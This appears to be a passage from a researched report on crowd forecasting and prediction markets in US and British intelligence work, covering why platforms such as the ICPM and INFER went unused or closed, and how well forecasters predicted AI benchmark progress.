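The same limit affects the people who receive the forecast. One official told Samotin and colleagues that readers struggled to interpret probabilities without the logic behind them, which the ICPM didn't systematically collect. Others said they would want to know how many people had taken part, who they were and how accurate the platform had been. The operators of a classified market can easily publish its past accuracy to cleared readers, but they may not be able to reveal that the three people who moved the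 price all work on one sensitive programme. Readers would need to know that to judge the forecast. The first official also thought the ICPM's output was hard to cite under the rules for documenting inferences in finished reports. Unlike an intercept or an embassy cable, a price of 40 percent doesn't give an analyst a source to cite.

Prices in any prediction market come without explanations, so secrecy is only part of the reason a classified market's prices lack them. An agency could ask traders for a short written reason with each trade, and show readers the reasons they are cleared to see.

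### Who decides what happened?

Many of the events intelligence agencies most want to forecast happen in secret, which makes the forecasts hard to score. The ICPM mostly avoided this problem by asking about events that would become public. Administrators typically resolved a question using reporting from BBC News, Reuters or The Economist's website, or at least two independent reports. They could consult outside experts in a dispute, or void the question. These rules seem to have worked, since administrators resolved all but two of the 105 questions that researchers wrote from classified reports.

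But the rules push a secret market towards events that journalists will cover, where secret information helps least. By the last weeks before an election or a ceasefire, a newspaper reader knows much of what an intelligence officer knows. This may partly explain why the ICPM did no better than the volunteers' public market.

Administrators could instead resolve questions using classified reports, but then the evidence that decides the outcome may come from the same sources as the forecasts. A 2002 question on whether Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, resolved using intelligence reporting at the end of that year, would have resolved as "yes". Traders who believed Curveball would have earned points, and any sceptics would have lost points and influence. Inspectors discovered the error only after the invasion, when they could look for themselves. For questions like this, an agency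 would have to wait years to score anyone, or accept that it is measuring agreement with its own reports. Outsiders face the same difficulty with commercial secrets, including those of AI companies.

### Betting with official secrets

On a public market with real money, the danger is that officials will trade too readily. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* (2026) contrasts the Pentagon's abandoned 2003 market, which would have required special access, with private platforms such as Polymarket, which don't have the old barriers to entry.

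In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Soon afterwards, reporters noticed that a new Polymarket account had made a large profit by betting that he would lose power. In April US prosecutors charged an American soldier with using classified knowledge of the operation to make a profit of more than $400,000 on bets of roughly $33,000. In February Israeli prosecutors had charged an army reservist and a civilian with using secret military information to bet on Israeli operations. These charges don't establish that anyone traded on secrets.

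Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains the American legal test for such cases. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these contracts, must show that a person intentionally traded on important non-public information, or passed it on, in breach of a duty of trust to its source. The test comes from the misappropriation theory of insider trading. The older theory, based on a duty to shareholders, doesn't fit an event such as a coup, which has no shareholders. An official who trades on a secret he promised to keep would seem to fit the misappropriation theory easily. But prosecution comes after the trade, when any damage to an operation has already happened.

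A trade by someone who knows a secret makes a prediction market's price more accurate, which is the market's purpose, but it can also warn the target. If the market's probability of a raid jumps from 10 to 40 percent overnight, the people due to be raided can see it as easily as anyone else.

Yet the Venezuelan case, if the charges are right, suggests that public prices are an unreliable guide to what insiders know. A return of more than ten to one means that the trader paid an average price below 10 percent. The price therefore still implied that Maduro's fall was unlikely, even while somebody who knew about the operation was buying. Insiders have good reasons to trade quietly, since they get better prices and are less likely to be caught.

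A hostile government could also trade to mislead. In the earlier example, pushing the coup price back down from 40 to 10 percent would cost about 139 points. Even if each point were worth a thousand dollars, a state planning a surprise attack could afford that. Other traders could profit by correcting the price if they had reason to believe it was wrong, but secrecy hides the evidence they would need. A closed market makes this manipulation much harder, although a spy with a clearance could still attempt it.

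### Pooling without showing sources

An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that traders in a market can express confidence in an outcome without disclosing what they know. An exchange of reports doesn't allow this. The article proposes a closed market for analysts from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

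Suppose three services each start from a 10 percent chance that a state will attack its neighbour. One has an intercept that triples the odds, another has satellite images that double them, and the third has an agent whose report also doubles them. Working alone, the first service would forecast 25 percent and the others 18 percent each, and none of them might sound an alarm. In a shared market, the first service moves the price to 25 percent, the second to 40 and the third to 57. The services have combined their evidence into one forecast without sharing any documents.

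This depends on the three sources being separate. If the agent and the intercept trace back to the same boastful colonel, the price should have stopped at 40 percent, but no trader can know that. Allies who protect their sources from each other run this risk constantly. They could reduce it by letting a few trusted officials see where each service's information came from and discount the duplicates. Those officials would need unusually wide access, which agencies may refuse, but this would disclose far less than circulating the reports themselves.

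The officials interviewed by Samotin and colleagues leaned towards more openness. Eighteen of the 25 gave an opinion on classification.

| Preferred platform | Officials |
|---|---|
| Unclassified only | 9 |
| One classified and one unclassified, run together | 6 |
| Classified only | 3 |

An official who wanted only a classified platform feared that an open one would cause leaks. Another, who wanted both, thought an open platform would attract more participants and so be more valid. A third, who favoured an unclassified platform, worried that a classified one would be too "myopic". All of the interviewees supported inviting allies, and nine mentioned the Five Eyes. One thought including them would probably work only on an unclassified platform, which is a practical objection to the Lowy Institute proposal. Another suggested that a non-governmental organisation could host the platform.

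Most of these people had some connection with forecasting projects, so the vote is weak evidence of what agencies as a whole would accept. Their preference is still sensible for most questions. If the outcome will be public and the question reveals nothing, classification adds little information and excludes a larger and more varied crowd. Britain's Cosmic Bazaar takes a middle course by admitting officials from across government. Its questions, according to The Economist, have included the extent of Arctic sea ice and the fall in covid rates, and revealing that the government had asked about those would be unlikely to embarrass it.

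The six who wanted paired platforms seem to have the better answer for the questions where secrets matter most. An agency could post the same question on both platforms and copy the public forecast onto the classified network, without letting any information go the other way. If the public says 10 percent and the cleared officials say 40, then either the officials know something important or they are all relying on the same doubtful report. A single question won't show which, but after a few hundred, the scores would show how much the secrets had helped, and on which subjects.

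## Were the forecasts used or ignored?

Few of the ICPM's forecasts reached the reports that decision-makers read. One insider told Samotin and colleagues that analysts had cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports over its ten years. Traders had made about 190,000 forecasts by early 2018, so at most one report cited the market for every 9,500 forecasts. Politicians stopped an earlier market before the public could trade on it.

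### The market that never opened

In 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's most speculative research, began supporting work on prediction markets. One project, the Policy Analysis Market, brought together a small company, Net Exchange, and professors at George Mason University, including Robin Hanson. According to Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, the plan was for traders to forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement in each of eight Middle Eastern countries for each quarter. They could also trade on combinations, such as how a withdrawal of American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and the price of oil. Such combinations are much closer to the questions policymakers ask than a forecast of the chance of a coup by June.

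Combinations were hard to trade. In the first trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days. The team then tried a version of the automated market maker that could handle combinations. In laboratory experiments where six traders set 255 prices in five minutes, it was the most accurate of the designs they compared.

The organisers planned to start on 1 September 2003 with 100 testers, each given $100 to trade with, and to admit the public in January. On 28 July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project at a press conference. Dorgan told the Senate it was "unbelievably stupid" to think that a betting system could replace real intelligence (*DARPA and the Futures Market*, 2003). Wyden told MSNBC (2003) that trading corn futures was fine but that trading "terrorism and atrocity futures" was "morally over the line".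 Newspapers repeated the attack the next morning. *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004) reports that the Pentagon cancelled the programme later that day.

The senators had some basis for saying people would bet on individual terrorist attacks. A sample screen on the project's website included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as examples. DARPA had also recently described the wider programme to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel. Hanson maintains that the senators were wrong and that nobody in Congress asked the team whether the charge was true. He later blamed the cancellation on "unfortunate examples", according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003).

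Supporters also defended the market on principle. *A Case for Terror Futures?* (2003) pointed out that ordinary intelligence work can involve paying unsavoury people, while a market only collects opinions. Nobody could have made much money from an attack, because the organisers limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

The low limit is a good answer to the fear that terrorists would profit from their own plots, but not to Wyden's objection. Anyone who thinks a government shouldn't reward people when a leader is murdered will object even to a $20 reward. Play money would have met most of that objection, and the ICPM used it seven years later.

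The market might not have survived anyway. It belonged to the same Pentagon office as Total Information Awareness, a data-mining project that Senator Ron Wyden was trying to close on privacy grounds. The Senate had already removed the office's funding from its version of the defence bill. Wyden's *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003) called the market's cancellation "another step toward shutting down the entire TIA program".

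### A market without an owner

IARPA launched the ICPM in 2010 with the office that oversees analytic standards for the Director of National Intelligence. IARPA develops new techniques and then looks for another agency, a "transition partner", to run the ones that work. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the National Intelligence Estimates, took on that role for a while and then handed the market back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not their job, and the funding expired in 2020.

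*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) compares this with the "valley of death" in military procurement, where a technology is too mature for researchers to keep funding but not mature enough for anyone to buy. It also repeats two explanations from *Keeping Score*, a 2021 report from the same research centre, Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. The first is that some programmes advanced the science but were not designed for a particular user. The second is that officials can't look at a forecasting method as they can a stealth aircraft, so its benefits are hard to see.

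The figure of 10 to 20 citations is one person's estimate, and it probably understates the market's influence, because an analyst could have reconsidered a draft after seeing a price but not cited the market. Still, if many analysts had relied on the market, more than one or two of their reports a year would probably have mentioned it.

ACE had even less effect on finished reports. None of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees knew of any attempt to include a prediction poll's output in one. But the Good Judgment Project's training module did circulate among analysts. If it helped them as much as it helped the volunteers, it may have been the tournament's most useful legacy to the agencies, though this would not show up in a count of citations.

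### Why officials thought the forecasts went unused

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. The median interviewee had spent 12 years in government, and their jobs had ranged from regional analyst to national security adviser. The researchers began with five possible explanations. They asked each person how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage and recorded which explanations the answer supported. An answer could support more than one.

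| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Number | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | 15 | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | 14 | Decision-makers can't act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | 12 | Analysts and readers don't know the platforms' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | 2 | Analysts are too busy to try a new tool |
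| Opacity | 8% | 2 | People distrust a method they don't know |

One of the bureaucratic complaints was that no agency had the job of bringing new analytic tools into use across the intelligence community. An official remarked that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Others thought analysts saw the platforms as a threat, because a market gives a junior analyst's trade the same weight as a senior one's and leaves a record of who was wrong. *Keeping Score*, as quoted by The Economist, suggested that established staff might regard such a system "as a factory worker might view a new assembly robot".

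Some analysts thought the market was a waste of time. One said he "truly did not know it was valuable at all" and had assumed its users were bored people without real jobs.

Scepticism about the ICPM's accuracy was not unreasonable. An analyst in 2015 had little evidence to go on, because the comparison between the ICPM and classified reports didn't appear until 2018. A year later, Mandel's reanalysis found that analysts working alone had done about as well as the market. Samotin and colleagues consider the platforms' accuracy established, so they attribute the doubts to a lack of awareness, and better publicity might have persuaded some sceptics.

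The researchers acknowledge most of the interviews' limits. They mainly approached people with some connection to forecasting projects, who may not be typical of intelligence officers. The five explanations came from academic literature, so the study could have missed other causes. The interviewees' opinions about why the forecasts went unused may also be wrong.

The main question also asked how to make future projects last, so the researchers had to infer why the ICPM had failed from proposed remedies such as "find a powerful sponsor". This may explain why opacity came last among the obstacles. When the researchers asked separately what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method, and several wanted to know who had taken part. The gap between the top three obstacles and the bottom two is too large to be chance, but the order within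 the top three means little.

### When does a precise probability matter?

The policymakers' lack of interest may have been reasonable. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent. Another thought the forecasting tools were designed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

A more accurate forecast doesn't help a decision-maker if it leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose an ambassador is deciding whether to evacuate an embassy. An evacuation would cost $10 million, and an attack on a full embassy would do harm that she values at $200 million. If evacuating would prevent all of that harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percent. She should evacuate whether the chance is 20 percent or 40 percent, so learning from a tournament which figure is right would not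 change her decision.

If evacuating also meant abandoning an aid project, and the total cost came to $60 million, the threshold would be 30 percent. She should then evacuate if the forecast is 40 percent but not if it is 20. A precise forecast is valuable when it could fall on either side of the threshold, and an organiser can't tell which questions meet that condition without knowing what officials are deciding. Few officials could state their threshold, but they could say what actions they are considering. Ciocca and colleagues recommend letting policymakers submit questions, with editors to make them clear and answerable.

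Many things policymakers want to know can't be turned into scorable questions. In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'*, Steven Rieber, who managed ACE for IARPA, gave an example from that year's official threat assessment, which expected "friction" around Taiwan to grow. Policymakers cared about this friction, but nobody could say exactly when it had grown.

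Rieber proposes breaking a vague question into several precise ones. Forecasters might give China a 30 percent chance of seizing an island in the South China Sea by a certain date if it is becoming more aggressive, a 10 percent chance if it isn't, and a 25 percent chance overall. These answers imply a 75 percent chance that China is becoming more aggressive, since 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 = 25.

This turns a crowd's precise forecasts into an answer to the minister's question, but a small change in a forecast can shift the answer substantially. If the forecasters had said 15 percent instead of 10, the implied chance would have fallen to 67 percent. Using several events instead of one would make the result more stable. Still, nobody can score the two conditional forecasts without first deciding whether China really was becoming more aggressive.

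The other objection is that a price comes without reasons. "You need to understand what leads to that higher probability judgment," Rieber told The Economist. Reasons make a forecast easier to believe, but they also affect what a government should do. If war is likely because two states are quarrelling over a dam, a mediator might help, but mediation over the dam would be pointless if the cause is a president who needs a victory before an election. The forecast could be 70 percent in either case. A minister can use the probability to decide whether to worry, but to choose a response she needs an account of the causes, which a traditional report provides.

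IARPA's next programme in this area, REASON, moved in that direction. It was meant to develop software that would instantly suggest improvements to analysts' reasoning while they worked.

### Sponsors, owners and mandates

Most of the officials who complained about lack of interest wanted a single senior "champion" and did not think that policymakers in general had to change. One suggested an under secretary, adding that "someone who controls money is always good". Another thought that putting a few crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, would make other offices want the same exposure. An official who had worked closely with the ICPM believed that a few stories of forecasts that had changed a decision would do more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

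He may be right about bureaucracies, but a few successes are poor evidence of accuracy, and one dramatic miss could undo their effect just as quickly. A champion can also leave, as the Pentagon's sponsors of numerical estimates did in the 1970s.

A forecasting platform would be safer with a permanent owner. When asked which part of government should run one, ten interviewees named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and eight named the National Intelligence Council, which is part of ODNI. Samotin and colleagues favour ODNI, ideally with a new office to bring analytic tools into use, because the council had already given the ICPM back.

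The most contentious remedy is to require analysts to mention relevant crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Sixty percent of the interviewees supported this. One thought it would stop people from cherry-picking evidence as a report moved up the chain of command. Opponents feared that analysts would treat the requirement as a formality, or resent it and turn against the platform.

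Ciocca and colleagues appear to draw on the same interviews but give a different impression. They write that nearly everyone wanted analysts to explain disagreements, but that officials worried that requiring analysts to include forecasts would make the rules too rigid. The interviewers asked about both requirements in one question, so the two accounts are compatible if the support was mostly for explaining disagreements.

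Experience with Directive 203 supports the opponents, because analysts haven't always used the scale of probability terms it requires. A narrower rule might work better. Analysts would add a sentence explaining the difference only if the platform's forecast was, say, 25 percentage points or more from their own. This would take little time and would draw attention to cases where the crowd might know something they don't. It would also fit existing practice, since National Intelligence Estimates already record dissents. But it could apply only to reports for which somebody had asked the crowd a matching question, probably a small share.

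Ciocca and colleagues also recommended presenting forecasts as percentages, with an explanation of the question and of who had answered it. They preferred polls to markets because polls are easier to explain. The officials they interviewed gave, on average, a 74 percent chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. That period ends in about 2032, but the forecast may be hard to score because the question didn't define "adopt".

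### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The officials were optimistic partly because of Britain's forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar. In its first year it collected more than 10,000 forecasts from 1,300 people in 41 government departments and several allied countries, although only about 200 took part regularly. By November 2021 it had collected 19,000 forecasts. Participants work on 30 to 40 questions at a time, may use only public information, and compete for virtual badges and branded notebooks.

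The British design avoids several of the problems that American officials described. The site is unclassified, so people can log in from home. It is also anonymous, so a junior data scientist can contradict an ambassador without either knowing who the other is. Users comment on each other's forecasts and vote for the best comments, so the site collects arguments as well as numbers.

There is also some evidence that people used the results. In October 2020, answers to a question on the site about Mozambique suggested that jihadists there were more dangerous than officials had thought. Others in government then looked at the country more closely, and the crowd's concern later proved justified. The Economist also reported that forecasts were "trickling into" the work of teams dealing with covid-19 and counter-terrorism.

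The Mozambique case is the closest these platforms have come to a successful strategic warning. The crowd's forecast differed from the official view, which was enough to draw the attention of analysts who had been absorbed by the pandemic. The forecasters didn't have to persuade a minister to act on a percentage. But the story comes from officials who had reason to be proud of the site, and they didn't say whether the closer look changed any policy. They also called the site's top 20 forecasters "incredibly accurate" but gave no scores.

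Cosmic Bazaar also belonged to a government office. RAND's *RFI Blog* describes it as a programme of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which sets analytic standards across the British government. It was still running in February 2023, when it began to collaborate with the American platform INFER.

### Foretell, INFER and RAND

INFER began as Foretell, a public forecasting site run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In September 2021 Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would try crowd forecasting again. The following January the University of Maryland's government-funded Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security absorbed Foretell into a larger project, INFER. *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022) described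 the aim to forecasters as "early warning" about important trends in science and technology. The first topics included AI, quantum computing and biotechnology.

The first of three planned platforms, open to the public, launched in February 2022. The other two, for civilian agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence community, were due later that year. Much of the early money came from a charity, Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $7,993,780 over two years to the Maryland laboratory for two platforms that would help to answer policymakers' questions. The grant paid for the software and staff, but it also let the project begin without any government office committing much of its own budget.

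The research organisation RAND took over the public site in February 2024 and later renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In an announcement, RAND (2024) described classified government sites only as something the earlier programme had hoped to add.

The site's users made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions in 2024, according to a year-end review by RAND (2024). In the review's examples, RAND researchers used the forecasts to study Russian propaganda before the 2025 German elections and China's ability to make advanced chip-making machines, and an unnamed part of the US government commissioned forecasts on security crises around the world, partly to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. The ICPM had struggled to find customers like these. But the review doesn't identify a decision that the forecasts changed.

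In May 2025 RAND still hoped to make the programme the world's leading source of crowd forecasts on policy (RAND, 2025). That October it joined the forecasting site Metaculus in a tournament for university students, with rewards that included a year among RAND's "Pro Forecasters". By August 2026 the programme had closed. Its website is now a read-only archive, where RAND doesn't say why the programme ended.

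| Platform | Who could take part | Participation | Reported use | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPM | US officials and contractors with top secret clearance | 4,300 people, 190,000 forecasts by early 2018 | 10 to 20 finished reports | Funding ended in 2020 |
| Cosmic Bazaar | British officials and some allies | 1,300 people, 10,000 forecasts in the first year | Closer attention to Mozambique; covid-19 and counter-terrorism teams | Running in February 2023 |
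| Foretell, INFER and RAND | Anyone | 3,433 people, 200,901 forecasts in total | Research for government clients | Closed by August 2026 |

A shortage of forecasts or written reasons can't explain why the American platforms closed. RAND's archive holds 183,752 written rationales, or about nine for every ten forecasts. The platforms therefore offered more than a market price, though a policymaker would still have needed someone to condense thousands of comments into a page of argument. Britain's Cosmic Bazaar had far fewer forecasts in its first year, but it belonged to an office with a lasting interest in how the government's analysts work. Its success is only one case, but it fits the interviewees' emphasis on ownership.

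### What remains in Washington

As of late 2026, the US government's two best-known sources of crowd forecasts, the ICPM and the public platform that RAND inherited, are gone. The Economist wrote in 2021 that some tournaments survived in the Pentagon and elsewhere. A classified platform could also exist without outsiders knowing. The government forecasts by other means too. The CIA's Political Instability Task Force, for example, predicts unrest mainly from statistics on past cases. It began in 1994 and was still active in 2022, according to a list of such programmes by Ciocca and colleagues.

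ODNI, which interviewees suggested most often as the owner, has since shrunk. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would cut its staff by more than 40 percent. She also abolished the National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, which studied long-term trends and which one interviewee had proposed as a home for crowd forecasting. The cuts make a successor to the ICPM less likely, because ODNI now has less room for a project it couldn't place when it had more staff. They didn't cause the end of the ICPM itself, which had lost its funding five years earlier.

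Researchers continue to make the case for forecasting in intelligence analysis. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as a supplement to analysts' established methods. Ciocca and colleagues made the same argument in 2022, when the platform meant to supply the forecasts had just opened.

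## How well have forecasters predicted technology, and AI in particular?

The crowds in ACE and on the ICPM mostly forecast politics, conflict and prices, where past cases are easy to find. A jump in AI capability is a technological event that may have few precedents. IARPA also tested crowds on technology through the ForeST programme, which ran from June 2013 to June 2015 and funded SciCast, a public prediction market at George Mason University.

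### SciCast and its linked questions

SciCast attracted more than 10,000 participants and posed more than 700 questions, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*. The questions covered products and research, including the price of Google Glass when it went on general sale, when someone would demonstrate a working graphene antenna, and whether a Pentagon project on mobile hotspots would enter its third phase by June 2015.

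SciCast's main innovation was to link its questions. Suppose the market gives a 40 percent chance that Amazon will deliver a package by drone before 2018, and a 50 percent chance that regulators will approve such flights. A user can split the first forecast into two, for example 70 percent if regulators approve and 10 percent if they don't. The overall chance stays at 40 percent. But if regulators approve, the delivery forecast rises to 70 percent before anyone makes another trade.

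Linked questions also let users make more forecasts with the same points. With b at 100 in Hanson's formula, the user could lose at most 69 points on the first of these two forecasts and 139 on the second. A simple program would make her set aside 208 points to cover both. But only one of the two conditions can come true, so she needs just 139. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) built this reduction into the market's accounting in *SciCast*.

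IARPA credited SciCast with accuracy up to 40 percent better than its benchmarks but did not name the benchmarks. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) states that the SciCast method did 40 percent better than a simple average in a two-year test on geopolitical questions. SciCast had opened only a few months before the article came out, so the test was almost certainly of DAGGRE, the university's ACE tournament entry, which used an earlier version of the same market. If IARPA was repeating that figure, the figure supports the market's design but is not evidence that a crowd can forecast technology.

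Trading on SciCast was thin for the number of questions. Its organisers planned for about 3,000 users a month (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*). Laskey and colleagues reported about 200 forecasts a day across roughly 800 questions, so the average question received one every four days. Hanson wrote in *Announcing: SciCast*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the team wasn't allowed to pay participants. When it later got permission to experiment, small payments for activity produced large spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

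According to the encyclopedia entry *SciCast*, the market stopped in 2015 when its main IARPA funding ended. Its organisers had expected a sponsor that autumn, but none had appeared by January 2016. SciCast had lasted less than two years, and the Amazon question still had about two years to run. An organisation that wants scored forecasts of technology has to keep operating until its questions resolve.

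A market also depends on somebody thinking of the right question. Another IARPA programme, Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), announced in September 2011, tried to find emerging fields automatically by searching scientific papers and patents (IARPA, 2011). Jason Matheny, who managed ForeST, explained in AFCEA's *Decoding the Future for National Security* that scientists often begin to cite a small group of publications more heavily before a major breakthrough. *An indicator of technical emergence* describes one product of the research, a program that calculates such indicators for any chosen topic. ForeST later used indicators of this kind to write questions.

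Rising citations show which fields excite scientists, but many of those fields produce little, so an analyst would need to know how often the signal is a false alarm. The method also can't detect work that companies don't publish.

### The jump of June 2022

Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran the best early test of AI forecasting. In August 2021 it asked forecasters to predict the highest scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

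The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level. The best MATH score at the start was 6.9 percent. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported that the crowd's forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 percent, while the actual score was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, the crowd's forecast was 57.1 percent and the actual score was about 68 percent. Both results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasters had guessed too low and been too sure of their guesses.

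The record score on MATH came from a Google model called Minerva, and the result appeared on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7 percent, and the crowd's forecast would have been too high. The crowd had not expected scores to pass 50 percent until 2025, a prediction that Steinhardt had found surprisingly bold, so a government relying on it would have expected that level three years too late.

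Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions, which may have made the forecasts look worse. Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety used different software, but the score reached in June 2022 was still at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

One reader of Steinhardt's results suggested that forecasters could have looked at how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks after their publication, which is the comparison-class method from the ACE training. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score went from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. Such comparisons would have supported a much wider range for MATH, although the reader admitted thinking of them only afterwards.

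The crowd somewhat underestimated how quickly AI systems would get better at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat overestimated how quickly they would get better at classifying images altered to fool them. Steinhardt called this second skill robustness, and progress on it matters for safety.

### Superforecasters against AI specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the scores.

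| What AI systems achieved | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and specialists both expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters underestimated it by much more. On average, they gave the actual outcomes a 9.7 percent chance, compared with 24.6 percent from the specialists.

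The four outcomes all reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate failures. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates. If a single cause had determined all four, the chance could have been as high as the lowest of the four estimates, 2.3 percent (about 1 in 43), which would still make the result a big surprise for the superforecasters.

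Part of the explanation is that some of them were slow to notice news. Minerva's result came out around the time that participants entered their first forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) found that the superforecasters initially gave only a 5 percent chance that MATH scores would exceed 55 percent by 2024, although the record already stood at 50 percent. They later raised their forecasts. The specialists forecast higher scores from the start, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

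Steinhardt ranked several groups' forecasts for MATH and MMLU. The public forecasting site Metaculus came first, about level with his own forecasts, followed by the tournament's AI specialists, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. He had earlier thought, based on hallway conversations, that AI researchers were worse at forecasting than professional forecasters. He suspected that specialists do better when they have to write down a probability and are rewarded for being right.

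Inside knowledge also kept some specialists from answering certain questions. One participant in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest later wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew how well GPT-4 had done, many months before the public did.

The specialists' advantage was limited to AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the specialists. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters' caution about new technology therefore made them less accurate than the specialists on AI but more accurate on carbon capture. Anyone choosing forecasters for a warning system would need to know in advance whether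 such caution was warranted for the technology in question.

### What a trend line can and can't do

The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

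The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A trend line wouldn't necessarily have predicted AI progress. When Steinhardt's contest opened, researchers had tested only a few systems on MATH, all with low scores, so there was hardly a trend to extend.

Even with plenty of data, a forecaster has to choose which trend to follow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one participant explains his estimate that driverless cars will have a 2.2 percent share of ride-hailing in 2027. The median expert expected 7.3 percent that year. He assumes that the share will roughly double each year, reaching 17.3 percent in 2030. His method is reasonable, but he notes that a single year without growth, for example after an accident and a regulatory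 backlash, would change the forecast dramatically.

### A good year for forecasters

Forecasters did much better in 2025. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. Most were fairly junior and already expected rapid progress, and half thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

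| Measure | Level when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after a new model) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% (72% after a new model) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
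| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. The forecasters may have done well because they followed AI closely and were willing to predict large changes. But believing in fast progress was not enough by itself, since those who expected human-level AI soonest were no more accurate than the others.

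The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the benchmark most closely tied to a dangerous capability. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would look like evidence that a model was good at cyberattacks.

The survey also included forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models, which could be low, medium, high or critical in each of several areas. The forecasters gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65 percent chance that the autonomy rating would do the same, and a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three increases happened. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26 on the 0-to-1 scale, slightly worse than saying 50 percent each time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's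 skill.

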